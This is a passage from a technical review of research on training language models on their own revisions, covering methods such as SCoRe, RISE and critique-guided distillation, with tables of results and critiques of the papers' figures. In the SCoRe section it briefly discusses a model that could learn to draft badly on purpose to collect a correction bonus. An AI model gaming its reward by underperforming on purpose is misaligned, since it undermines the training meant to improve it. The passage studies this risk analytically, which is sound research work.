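| GPT-3 fine-tuned on drafts | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| The drafter | 35.0% | 22.5% |

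The scores are lower in 2023 largely because the human summaries were better. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to those of Reddit users 72% of the time. With only 100 examples, the 2023 student did worse than the drafter, unlike the 2022 student. Scheurer and colleagues suspect the feedback explains this difference, because in 2022 the researchers wrote it themselves and often specified what the revision should include.

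In both years, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the drafts did better than the model that had written them, so some of the student's lead over the drafter did not come from revision. That part was 9 of the 16 points in 2022 and about 5 of 9 in 2023. The benefit of revision was the student's lead over the model trained on drafts, which was 7 points in 2022 and 4 in 2023. Choosing the best of 64 drafts with a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) beat every fine-tuned model in 2023, but it took much more computation per answer.

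The 2023 study did not compare the revisions with human summaries, only with the drafts, which they beat 69.1% of the time. If preferences combine the way chess ratings do, we can roughly estimate the revisions' win rate against human summaries by multiplying the odds of a draft beating a human summary (22.5 to 77.5) by the odds of a revision beating a draft (69.1 to 30.9). This gives about 39%. The same calculation on the 2022 figures gives 57%, close to the measured 54%. On this estimate, the 2023 student's win rate of 31.3% was only about halfway between those of the drafts and the revisions. The estimate mixes results from different posts, but it is a reason not to treat the 2022 result as proof that the student loses none of the revisions' quality.

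Some of the loss could arise because only the annotator knew which shortcoming they considered most important. When the model revised without feedback, it addressed the annotator's main point 30.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the chosen revisions made with feedback. So some of these points could be inferred from the post and draft, but probably not all of them. The annotators' own summaries covered the main point 74.0% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how easily someone else could have guessed it, because the same person wrote both the summary and the feedback.

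Length may explain part of the gain. Choosing the longest of the five revisions beat choosing one at random 65.0% of the time, while using the model's own judgement to choose beat it only 56.0% of the time. Because 77% of the feedback was about missing content, a longer summary was often better. But a student model can learn to write longer summaries without learning which details matter.

### Revised programs

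Code allows a cleaner test, because a program can check the answers. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, also used one pretrained model, CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, both to write the drafts and as the starting point for the student. This small open model, which writes Python programs, made 30 attempts at each of 974 beginners' problems. On 321 of them, every attempt failed the unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the output.

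For problems of this kind, annotators picked a failed program, explained what was wrong with it and repaired it with as few edits as possible, which took 27 minutes per example on average. CodeGen could hardly use the explanations at first. With one worked example in its prompt, only 2.0% of its revisions passed the tests, compared with 0.4% when the explanations were meant for other problems. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model on 44 of the human repairs to act as a reviser, and its pass rate rose to 19%. On 78 of another 128 problems, the reviser wrote at least one correct program in 30 tries. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh copy of CodeGen on those 78 problem statements, each paired with one correct program.

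The next table shows how often the resulting models solved 100 other problems on the first attempt. All of them except the untrained model were trained on solutions to the same problems.

| What CodeGen trained on | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26% | 59% |
| The reviser's programs, based on human feedback | 36% | 68% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
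| Reference solutions supplied with the problems | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's revisions, one worked example in its prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's revisions, two worked examples in its prompt | 25% | 59% |

The gain from 26% to 36% is the clearest evidence in these early studies that training on revisions improves first answers, since the untrained and trained models differ only in the 78 examples. But it doesn't show whether the trained model's first answers are as good as the revisions. The unit tests had removed every wrong revision, so a model that learned the examples perfectly would have solved all the training problems, and the 36% measures how well training on them carries over to new problems. The reviser's 19% can't be fairly compared with the 36% either, because it comes from problems the drafter had failed 30 times in a row, while the 100 test problems included easy ones.

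Human repairs and the reviser's programs worked about equally well as training data. They differed by three percentage points, which is too little to rank them with only 100 test problems. The reference solutions were also correct and written by people, but training on them left the first-attempt score slightly below that of the untrained model. The repairs and the reviser's programs both stayed close to something CodeGen had written. The reference solutions included more programs to which CodeGen assigned very low probability, and Chen and colleagues think this made them harder to learn from.

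Chen and colleagues blame InstructGPT's poor results on its feedback. In a sample of 50 critiques of failed programs, InstructGPT found nothing to fix in 14% and made unrelated comments in 8%. But InstructGPT also wrote the revisions, so the poor results could come from either. In a further experiment, InstructGPT revised programs for up to 200 problems, and Chen and colleagues trained CodeGen only on the correct revisions. The scores still didn't reach 36%. Since all of those revisions were correct, bad critiques can't have left errors in them, so the shortfall must come from which problems InstructGPT solved or how it wrote its programs. The second explanation would fit the weak results from the reference solutions.

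The summary results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. GPT-3 scored 2.4 points higher after training on the model's revisions than after training on human summaries, even though people generally thought the human summaries were better. That difference is small given the standard error of 1.7 on each score, but Scheurer and colleagues found it in the same direction at every size of training set. They suggest that the model can imitate revisions more closely, since its loss was lower on new revisions than on new human summaries. That inference is shaky because the loss includes the entropy of the texts, and revisions by a single model may be more predictable than summaries by 31 people. Training on revisions also changed GPT-3's original behaviour more than training on human summaries did, which surprised the researchers and doesn't fit the idea that learning from revisions requires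 a smaller change.

### Training with and without the draft

These experiments all left the draft out of the training data. In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) tested keeping the draft in. They collected 1,000 prompts with answers, about a quarter of which were written by people and the rest by fairly weak models. Annotators scored each answer, wrote a critique of its good and bad points, and revised it. Jin and colleagues then trained three models on these records. The first learned to write the revision directly from the prompt, the second to write the original answer and then the revision, and the third to write the answer, the critique and then the revision.

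They then compared the final answers on 486 new prompts. The model that wrote all three texts beat the directly trained one in 64.0% of comparisons judged by crowdworkers and 70.0% of those judged by GPT-4. The model that skipped the critique also beat the directly trained one, with win rates of 58.5% with crowdworkers and 68.8% with GPT-4. Adding the critique made a smaller difference, with win rates of 54.0% and 56.9% over the model that skipped it.

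Jin and colleagues conclude that high-quality revisions can't explain the whole improvement, because the directly trained model learned from the same revisions. That seems right. At least with 1,000 examples, direct training did not make first answers as good as revisions written after a draft and a critique. But this compares one model's first answer with another's revision. The revising model also wrote two or three times as many texts for each prompt, and its drafts were not scored separately. Those drafts may even have been worse than the directly trained model's first answers, because the revising model was also trained to reproduce the weak original answers.

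### Later replications

Two later studies repeat the steps of Constitutional AI with small open models, but they score the models only after a further stage of training. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) first fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to follow instructions. The model then revised its answers to harmful questions, and Zhang trained it on about 10,000 of the revisions. Next, GPT-4o chose between pairs of the model's answers, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these choices with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so.

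Harmful requests succeeded 42% of the time with the final model, compared with 71% for the instruction-tuned model it came from. Both rates are for first answers, but they don't separate the effect of the revisions from that of GPT-4o's choices. They also come from a single set of harmful prompts, which is limited evidence of robustness. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness with two questions per conversation, the average score fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss was on the second question, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with 6.84 to 6.63 on the first. The second question follows up on the first answer, so the model may have become worse at continuing from its own text, though Zhang did not test this directly.

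The final model also ended some answers by repeating the same polite closing lines, wishing the user a great day each time. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which ended in strings of repeated emojis, and calls it model collapse, a term for models that degenerate after training on generated text. The student seems to have learned the repetition along with the harmlessness, as one would expect, since direct training acts on the whole revision.

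Zhang also argues that small models can't improve themselves this way and that the ability emerges with size. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because it used one model size and didn't train a larger model on the same emoji-filled revisions. Cleaning the revisions before training, which Zhang suggests, is a simpler remedy, but the paper doesn't test it.

The other replication is in *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), which compared a constitution based on people's stated values and reasons with one inferred only from their choices between answers. For each constitution, an instruction-tuned Mistral model drafted, critiqued and revised answers to 2,000 harmful prompts, and Bell and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version of Mistral-7B on the revisions. Like Zhang, they then trained on a model's choices between answers.

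The researchers compared the two finished models only with each other. On 100 harmful prompts, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model with the values-based constitution and in 37% from the other. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two were nearly equal, at 62.4% and 62.1%. The difference in harmful suggestions suggests that the content of the principles matters, but it can't be attributed to the revisions, because the same principles also guided the later choices between answers. Without scores for the drafter, the revisions or the model straight after fine-tuning, the results don't show how much of either constitution the models learned from the revisions.

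IterAlign is more informative, because it has no preference stage and the same model writes the drafts and trains on the revisions. In *ITERALIGN*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave red-team prompts to models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. GPT-3.5 flagged the bad answers, and GPT-4 wrote principles to address their faults. The model revised its answers according to these principles and was fine-tuned on the revisions, and the process then continued with more prompts.

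Most of the evaluation tested the models' ability to recognise good answers rather than write them. On one set of comparisons between better and worse answers, for example, Vicuna-7B improved from 75.1% to 81.4%. The paper also reports a rise from 67.4% to 81.4% for Llama-2-7B, and argues from this that the method can beat Meta's training on human feedback, which reached 78.3%. The 81.4% figure for Llama-2-7B must be a mistake, because the model's scores in the four categories range from 63.9% to 81.4% and average about 69%. Its best result was 73.8%, with a different set of red-team prompts.

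People also judged written answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The share they found satisfactory rose from 29.2% to 44.2% for Vicuna-13B and from 28.3% to 55.8% for the chat version of Llama-2-13B. The pretrained version of Llama-2-13B rose only from 7.5% to 10.0%. As in the coding experiment, these scores are for first answers before and after training, with no score for revisions on the same questions.

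Chen and colleagues report that, during training, GPT-3.5 found no bad answers after revision and, in later rounds, hardly any among the models' first answers. By this standard, first answers came close to the quality of revisions. The standard was crude, because GPT-3.5 only labelled answers positive or negative, and the paper gives no failure rates for first answers by round. Models already trained on earlier revisions also appear to have produced the later ones. If so, direct training did not stop them from revising successfully, at least when GPT-4 supplied the principles.

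## Training on the revising step itself

Training on the revising step gives the model a draft as context and trains it only on the revision, so first drafts can improve only through the parameters that drafting and revising share. The amount of the gain that carries over to first drafts varies between experiments, from almost none to most of it.

### SCoRe on maths problems

The most detailed measurements come from Google DeepMind's *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which compared several ways of teaching Gemini models to correct their own answers without external feedback. The paper's own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the kinds of answers that receive higher rewards more likely.

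They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. After each first answer, the model received the same instruction to correct any errors there might be and rewrite the solution. An answer key determined the rewards during training, but the model got no help from it during the test.

| Further training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
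|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuning on paired wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | not reported | not reported |
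| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

The fix and break rates follow from the paper's figures, which give both as shares of all 500 problems.

The untrained model revised poorly, fixing 23 of its 237 wrong drafts and spoiling 79 of its 263 right ones. For the second row, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on cases in which it had corrected a wrong answer. This is a version of STaR, which trains a model on its own successful outputs. Every draft in that data needed changing, and the trained model changed right answers at least as often as before. For the fourth row, they trained the model on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem. The model had not written those right answers as revisions. This training made it more careful but barely better at finding errors.

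SCoRe improved the revision gain on these problems by 15.6 percentage points, from −11.2 to 4.4, mainly by teaching the model to leave right answers alone. Breaking fewer right answers accounts for 14.4 of those points, and fixing more wrong ones accounts for only 1.2. The fix rate rose from 9.7% (23 of 237 wrong drafts) to 14.5% (29 of 200), but chance could produce that difference. The errors left after training were probably harder, so the true improvement in fixing could be larger than it looks.

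First attempts also rose by 7.4 points under SCoRe, but this is weak evidence about whether practice at revising helps drafting, because SCoRe's second stage rewards the first answer directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers produced slightly better first attempts, at 61.8%. SCoRe did better only with a second attempt, when it reached 64.4%, a gain of 2.6 points for roughly twice the generated text. The four models fine-tuned on corrections provide better evidence about drafting, and their first attempts changed by between −0.2 and +2.8 points.

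With SCoRe, revising drafts helped more than producing extra ones. With 32 answers per problem, majority voting over independent drafts gained 7.4 points, while using half the answers for drafts and half for revisions of them gained 10.5. Mirzaei later found that revision was no better than voting, but in models without this kind of training.

### Distribution shift and behaviour collapse

Kumar and colleagues trace the weak results of fine-tuning to two problems. One is distribution shift, which means that the drafts a model trains on differ from those it later has to revise. The model produced the training drafts before fine-tuning. As fine-tuning changes its drafts, they contain errors it has had less practice correcting.

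As training went on, the model trained on paired answers got better at correcting stored drafts from the original model, even for new problems, but worse at correcting its own current drafts. The same thing happened with programs. This kind of training raised the success rate for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost level with SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on another test, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Testing only on stored drafts would have made the two methods look about equally good.

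On-policy training avoids this mismatch but doesn't prevent the other problem, behaviour collapse, in which the model ends up hardly changing its first answer. In the extreme case in the fifth row of the table, revision changed the outcome on none of the 500 problems after training that included pairs of right answers. Kumar and colleagues found a milder form when they ran ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts and rewarded only the second. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped proposing different answers.

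The reason is that repeating a good first answer can earn as much reward on the training problems as successfully correcting a bad one. Suppose the coat problem is in the training set. One model drafts 96 dollars and revises it to 100, while another drafts 100 and repeats it. Both receive the full reward for the second answer.

The revision gain is (1 − a) × f − a × b, where a is first-attempt accuracy, f is the fix rate and b is the break rate. Once the model gets nearly all its training problems right at the first attempt, a is close to 1, so the reward hardly depends on f. It still depends on b, which the model can reduce to zero by copying its draft. On new problems the model makes more mistakes, and a reviser that only copies leaves all of them in place.

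Learning to draft well and learning to correct both generalise to new problems, although Kumar and colleagues write that only learning to correct does. Reinforcement learning on single answers raised first-attempt scores on the test problems by 9.2 points. A developer of self-correcting models would count a collapse as a failure, but it may be perfectly acceptable to someone who wants better first drafts.

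### SCoRe's two stages and its bonus

In its first stage, SCoRe discourages the model from copying its first answer by rewarding only the second. A strong penalty on KL divergence also keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The drafts therefore keep most of their errors, and the model can increase its reward only by changing them.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁) to the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the second answer's total reward is 3 for fixing a wrong draft, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −2 for spoiling a right one.

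The bonus could teach a model to draft badly on purpose if training credited the first answer with the total reward for both answers. A wrong draft followed by a right revision scores 3 in total, while two right answers score only 2. The results show no sign of deliberately bad drafts. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus, and the bonus raised second-attempt accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%.

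Leaving out the first stage lowered second-attempt accuracy to 61.4%. The differences in these comparisons amount to only 9 and 15 of the 500 test problems, so they support the design but don't measure its effect precisely. When Kumar and colleagues kept the first stage but replaced reinforcement learning in the second with fine-tuning on successful answers, first- and second-attempt scores fell to 56.2% and 58.4%.

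The coding experiment separates drafting from revising more clearly. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python exercises and tested it on HumanEval, a different set of 164 programming problems. The number it solved on the first attempt fell from 88 to 86 (53.7% to 52.4%), while its accuracy after a second attempt rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. It repaired 13 of 76 wrong programs before training and 25 of 78 afterwards, so the improvement came mostly from better repairs. This is close to a pure case of learning to revise without learning to draft, even though the second stage of training also rewarded the drafts.

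### RISE and several rounds of revision

In *Recursive Introspection*, published a few months before SCoRe, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained small open models to revise their answers over several turns. In their method, RISE, the model being trained makes one or more attempts at a problem. Then either a more capable model supplies a better answer, or the model writes 16 candidates and the researchers use an answer key to pick the best. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give the better answer when shown its earlier attempts, with more weight on answers that have higher rewards. Because the small models often ignored the required format, Qu and colleagues usually first trained them to imitate multi-turn examples from a capable model.

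The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems.

| Model | First turn | Vote over five independent first answers | Vote over five successive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.5% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| After the imitation stage | 32.9% | 45.4% | 39.2% |
| After two rounds of RISE | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the correct good answers alone | 27.4% | 42.2% | 34.0% |
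| Mistral 7B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 39.0% |
| After one round of RISE | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |

After the imitation stage, two rounds of RISE raised Llama 2's first-turn score by 4.4 points and its five-turn score by 15.8. One round raised Mistral 7B's first-turn score by 1.6 points and its five-turn score by 20.2. So most of the improvement appeared only when the models had earlier attempts to revise.

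The five-turn score, however, is the accuracy of a majority vote over all five answers, not of the fifth answer alone, and voting helps even when the answers are independent. After training, Llama 2 reached 51.0% by voting over five independent first answers and 55.0% by voting over five successive ones, a gain of 4.0 points. For Mistral 7B, the gain was 8.6 points. Before RISE, successive answers had done worse than independent ones in both models. The training therefore did teach revision, but much less than the jump from 37.3% to 55.0% suggests.

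Fine-tuning on the better answers without the failed attempts gave Llama 2 a first-turn score of 27.4%, below RISE's 37.3%. This suggests seeing failed attempts in training can help even when the model later answers from the prompt alone. Part of the gap probably has another cause, because 27.4% is also below the 32.9% that RISE's model scored after its imitation stage.

Qu and colleagues attribute RISE's advantage to the model's limited capacity. A small model may not be able to represent the jump from a problem straight to the right answer, but it may be able to represent each step from one attempt to a slightly better one. They compare this with image generators that remove noise from a picture over many steps instead of producing it at once. If they are right, no amount of training would give the first attempt the full benefit of revising.

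Their evidence for this is that the model assigned the right answer a higher probability when it worked through earlier attempts. But extra context can make an answer easier to predict regardless of the model's capacity. Stronger evidence is that the model solved some problems in five turns that it had missed even with many more independent first answers.

One of RISE's results fits this explanation less well. Llama 3 8B, trained for one round on its own best answers with no stronger teacher, improved from 45.3% to 65.6% on the first turn and from 52.5% to 73.8% over five turns. Nearly all of the gain was already present on the first turn. The training objective appears to include that turn, where the model sees only the prompt, so some of the gain may come from direct training on good answers. Mistral 7B gained only 3.1 points on the first turn and 0.5 over five turns from the same training.

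### Critique-Guided Distillation

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to SCoRe. The student is given a draft and a critique during training, but neither in the main tests. In the main experiment, the student, Llama 3.1 8B, answers 100,000 prompts collected from the web. The teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, critiques each answer and writes a better one, and the student learns to produce the better answer from the prompt, its own draft and the critique. The second experiment uses a student with 3 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion, both already trained for reasoning.

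The scores are averages over five maths tests, all from the prompt alone.

| What the student learned to write | Llama 3.1 8B | S1.1-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Reference answers | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Teacher's answers, written from the prompt alone | 43.7% | 41.7% |
| Teacher's critiques | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Teacher's revisions, with draft and critique in view | 46.9% | 46.1% |

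The paper gives an average of 35.4% for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, but the model's five scores average 39.7%. The gain over that model is therefore 6.4 points, not the reported 10.7.

For the larger student, training on revisions with the context in view beat training on the teacher's ordinary answers by 3.2 points. AMC23, a competition test with only 40 problems, accounts for 2.0 of those points, because the student trained on revisions solved 15 problems and the one trained on ordinary answers solved 11. A repeat with a different set of training problems gives stronger evidence for the advantage, because its 3.6-point lead came mainly from the larger tests. In that repeat, training on revisions scored slightly lower on AMC23.

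Neither comparison isolates the effect of showing the student the draft and critique, because the teacher wrote the two sets of answers under different conditions. The missing baseline would train the student on the same revisions while giving it only the prompt. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed the critique and kept the revised answers as targets, apparently with the draft still in view. They report a drop of "up to 114%" on AMC23, but accuracy can't fall by more than 100%. The figure would make sense if the model trained without critiques solved 17.5% of the problems, since 37.5% is 114% higher than that. That model would then have done worse than the untrained student, which solved 22.5%.

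A smaller experiment by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, with about 10,000 problems, is more convincing. All three versions used the same drafts and target answers, and only the critiques differed. They trained each version three times.

| Critique in the training context | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's actual error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Written about another problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
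| One fixed general remark | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |

This is the sort of control needed to test the theory of direct training, and it indicates that the content of a critique can affect first attempts even when the test includes no critique. The difference between a relevant critique and a general remark is modest: 1.5 points on MATH-500, two problems per run on one competition test, and one or two per run on the other.

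Another experiment by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues casts doubt on their view that the student internalises the skill of correcting errors. They trained versions of the student on 25,000 examples each, with different mixtures of right and wrong drafts. An even mixture gave the best average score, 39.9%, compared with 38.6% for only right drafts and 36.8% for only wrong drafts. If practice at repairing errors were the main cause of the improvement, the version trained only on wrong drafts should not have scored lowest.

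A simpler possibility is that the critique makes the target less surprising, so the student can learn from a stronger model with less disruption. Training on the reference answers had lowered Llama's average score by 5.8 points, so there was disruption to reduce. With a critique present, the average size of the gradient, which determines how training would change the parameters, fell by 27%. But the gradient measurement comes from a model that had already finished training with critiques, and that training may explain why a critique made answers easier for it to predict.

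Longer answers probably help as well. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, training raised the student's score from 1 right answer to 5 and the average length of its answers from 477 words to 2,110. When given 32 attempts per problem, the student solved 36.7% of the problems at least once before training and 37.8% after. Training seems to have made the student more likely to succeed on a single attempt without greatly increasing the number of problems it could solve at all.

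### Why the first attempts differ

The disagreement with RISE is smaller than it looks. RISE's first-turn gains seem small because they are usually measured after imitation training had already raised the score by more than 22 points. RISE scored 9.9 points higher on the first turn than fine-tuning on good answers alone. For both methods, then, the reported first attempts were better after training with a draft in view than after training on answers alone, though the controls were unequal.

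The teacher matters more in the comparison with SCoRe. Gemini learned from its own outputs, whereas Llama 3.1 8B learned from answers by a model almost nine times its size. Critique-Guided Distillation improved the first attempt by 5.6 points, and fine-tuning on that teacher's ordinary answers gave 2.4 of them. A strong teacher also supplied critiques of each draft, whereas SCoRe's fine-tuned baselines had only a wrong answer followed by a right one, without an explanation of the difference.

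The tests also measured different abilities. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues did not report a revision gain, or fix and break rates, for their trained student. It could have become better or worse at revising, or started copying its drafts, without changing its score from the prompt alone. SCoRe was designed to keep the second attempt different from the first, and its opening stage deliberately holds the first attempt fixed. A weak effect on drafting in SCoRe therefore doesn't show that every form of revising-step training affects drafting weakly.

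### Small models that learn from their own corrections

A stronger teacher isn't always necessary. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) trained two models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on factual questions. Each model wrote drafts and revisions. The researchers used the answer key to select revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, then trained the model only on the tokens of those revisions. They repeated this process for up to ten rounds.

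In the best version, Phi3-mini's first attempts rose from 29.4% to 39.2%, although no draft was a training target. Its second attempts reached 39.4%, so revision added almost nothing. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead had the trained model revise drafts from the original, frozen model, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 37.4%. Training the model to revise had therefore made its first answers about as accurate as answers produced in two steps.

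This is the clearest case of training on revision improving first drafts, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Each score is the best from any round on the 500 test questions, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. An answer also counted as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so a model could raise its score by mentioning more possible answers. The other model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, improved only from 21.2% to 23.6% with the same procedure, and its revisions stayed slightly worse than its drafts.

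The choice of examples made a large difference. With the same set-up otherwise, Phi3-mini's first attempts did not improve when the training data also included right answers that stayed right after revision. In Critique-Guided Distillation, however, a mix of right and wrong drafts worked best. One difference is that a teacher rewrote the right drafts there and could still improve them, while a small model that repeats its own right answer has little new to learn from.

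The gains are also hard to reconcile with the capacity argument. Qu and colleagues expected training on revisions to encourage made-up answers on questions that depend on knowledge, because another attempt can't supply a missing fact. The 500 training questions can hardly have taught Phi3-mini the facts needed to answer 500 different test questions. It more likely learned to state what it already knew in a form that counted as correct, or to recall it more reliably.

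### Code repair without a gain

Programs seem well suited to training on revision, because running them gives external feedback on what went wrong. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) added repair practice to reinforcement learning for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The model read a failing program with its error message and learned to write a correct program for the same problem, taken from another of its attempts or, if none had passed, from the reference solutions.

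Neither first attempts nor repairs improved on new problems. After five rounds, first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval fell from 79.6% to 77.1%, while reinforcement learning without the repair practice left it at 79.6%. The model repaired 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 after six rounds. But its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59.3% after the first round to 69.6% after the sixth. The numbers are small, each version had only one run, and Batjargal and Tomuro don't treat the differences as statistically significant.

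They measured a much larger effect on how far the model moved from its starting point. By the fifth round, its KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times that of the model trained without repair practice. They suggest that the three training tasks pulled the same parameters in different directions. These tasks were writing programs, repairing them and, as a minor task, choosing the better of two programs by answering with a single letter. The extra practice also added training steps, so the type of practice may not be the only cause.

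The repair examples shared a weakness with SCoRe's paired data. A correct program that takes a different approach doesn't show how to fix the failing one, and the model can learn to write the correct program while ignoring the draft. Batjargal and Tomuro also cite *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi and colleagues, 2026), in which one role creates bugs and another fixes them. That training made the model better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing bugs written by people. On-policy data matches the model's own mistakes, but a user may ask it to fix someone else's.

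### Revising before the first answer is finished

SCoRe has a mixed record on newer models. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with SCoRe and RISE as baselines and tested them on ten tasks, including maths, general knowledge and summaries. SCoRe lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 55.9 to 48.2 but raised that of Qwen3-8B from 60.9 to 64.0. RISE raised the average of Qwen2.5-7B to 57.7 but lowered its scores on both of the larger maths tests. Reimplementations can fail because of their settings, so these results don't overturn the original ones, but they show that the methods don't work reliably across all models and tasks.

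Han and colleagues' own method, proactive self-refinement, lets the model revise while it is still reasoning towards its first answer, rather than in a separate step. The model can mark a passage as a refinement and use it to correct or extend what it has written so far. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the answer's quality and format, and on how its quality compares with the average of several answers written without refinement. A clearly better answer gains 1 point, a clearly worse one loses 1, and one that differs little loses half a point, to discourage pointless revisions.

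This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 5.8 points, to 61.7. Instructing the untrained model to work this way lowered the average to 40.2, and fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour gave 57.0, so most of the gain came from the reinforcement learning. About 4.7 of the 5.8 points came from two tasks, the general-knowledge test MMLU and summarising news, while the score on GSM8K didn't change. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form, since another fine-tuning method that handles revision differently had nearly the same effect on those two tasks.

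On Qwen3-8B, proactive self-refinement raised the average score by 8.2 points and cut the number of tokens by 41.6%, so longer answers can't explain the improvement. The user gets a better first answer, but that answer already contains a draft and its corrections. The model's score when given only the prompt therefore doesn't show whether it now makes fewer mistakes or catches more of them before it finishes.

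## Training the first answer on revisions compared with drafts

Drafts are useful in training even when the model never reads them, because they show how well it already answers a prompt. The model has more to learn from a correct revision when most of its drafts are wrong than when most are right. Reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), which Song and colleagues introduced in February 2026, compares revisions with drafts in this way to train the first answer.

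### Two objectives

RLTF distinguishes two objectives. The multi-turn objective is the total reward for the draft and its revisions. The single-turn objective is the reward for an answer written from the prompt alone, which is what users get when nobody critiques the draft. A model can raise the multi-turn total by getting better at using critiques, without writing better drafts. It can also earn reward while ignoring the critiques, since the objective would be just as well defined if they were meaningless text.

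To improve the single-turn score, Song and colleagues tested two additions to ordinary reinforcement learning. One trains the model to predict critiques. The other, which they call self-distillation, trains the first answer on revisions. For each prompt, the model writes eight drafts, a critic comments on each, and the model revises each draft with the critique in view. Training then takes the probability of each revision given only the original prompt, and raises or lowers it according to a weight:

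weight = reward of the revision − average reward of the drafts for that prompt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts continues alongside this training, at up to a tenth of its strength. The revising prompt includes an instruction to write a fresh solution that mentions neither the draft nor the critique. Without that instruction, the drafter might learn to refer to a critique it had never received, much as the student in Yang and colleagues' experiments referred to a solution it had never seen.

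### Why the drafts make a better baseline

The amount subtracted from the reward is called the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the standard reinforcement-learning method in these experiments, samples several answers to a prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. This baseline fails for revisions when the critic is good. If 95% of revisions are right and each group has eight, all eight are right with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. When they are, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if most of its drafts were wrong.

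If the drafts are correct 30% of the time, comparing revisions with drafts gives each correct revision a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The table also includes rejection sampling, which is plain fine-tuning on only the correct revisions.

| Baseline | Right revision, all eight right | Right revision, seven of eight right | Wrong revision, seven of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the revisions | 0 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
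| Average of the drafts | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| None (rejection sampling) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When all the revisions are right, using the draft as a baseline amounts to fine-tuning on the revisions with a step size equal to the share of drafts that are wrong. The step size falls to 0.1 when 90% of drafts are right and to zero when all of them are. Rejection sampling gives easy and difficult prompts equal weight, and it discards wrong revisions, so the model learns nothing from them.

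Song and colleagues also considered weighting each revision by its reward minus the reward of its own draft. This weight is zero whenever both are right, so some good solutions go unused. A single draft's reward is also usually a noisier baseline than the average reward of eight drafts.

### Importance weighting

The revisions come from the reviser, so they are not a fair sample of what the drafter would write. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each update by

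π(revision | prompt) / π(revision | prompt, draft, critique),

where π is the probability the model gives to the text. Averaged over many revisions, the result is exactly the update that would raise the drafter's own expected reward, so the method is unbiased.

The weighting is also unstable. Suppose the drafter solves the coat problem with decimals half the time and fractions half the time, while the reviser uses decimals 99% of the time. A revision with decimals gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5, and one with fractions gets 0.5/0.01, or 50. The average is right, but one revision in a hundred moves the parameters about 100 times as far as the others, and a small batch may contain several such revisions or none.

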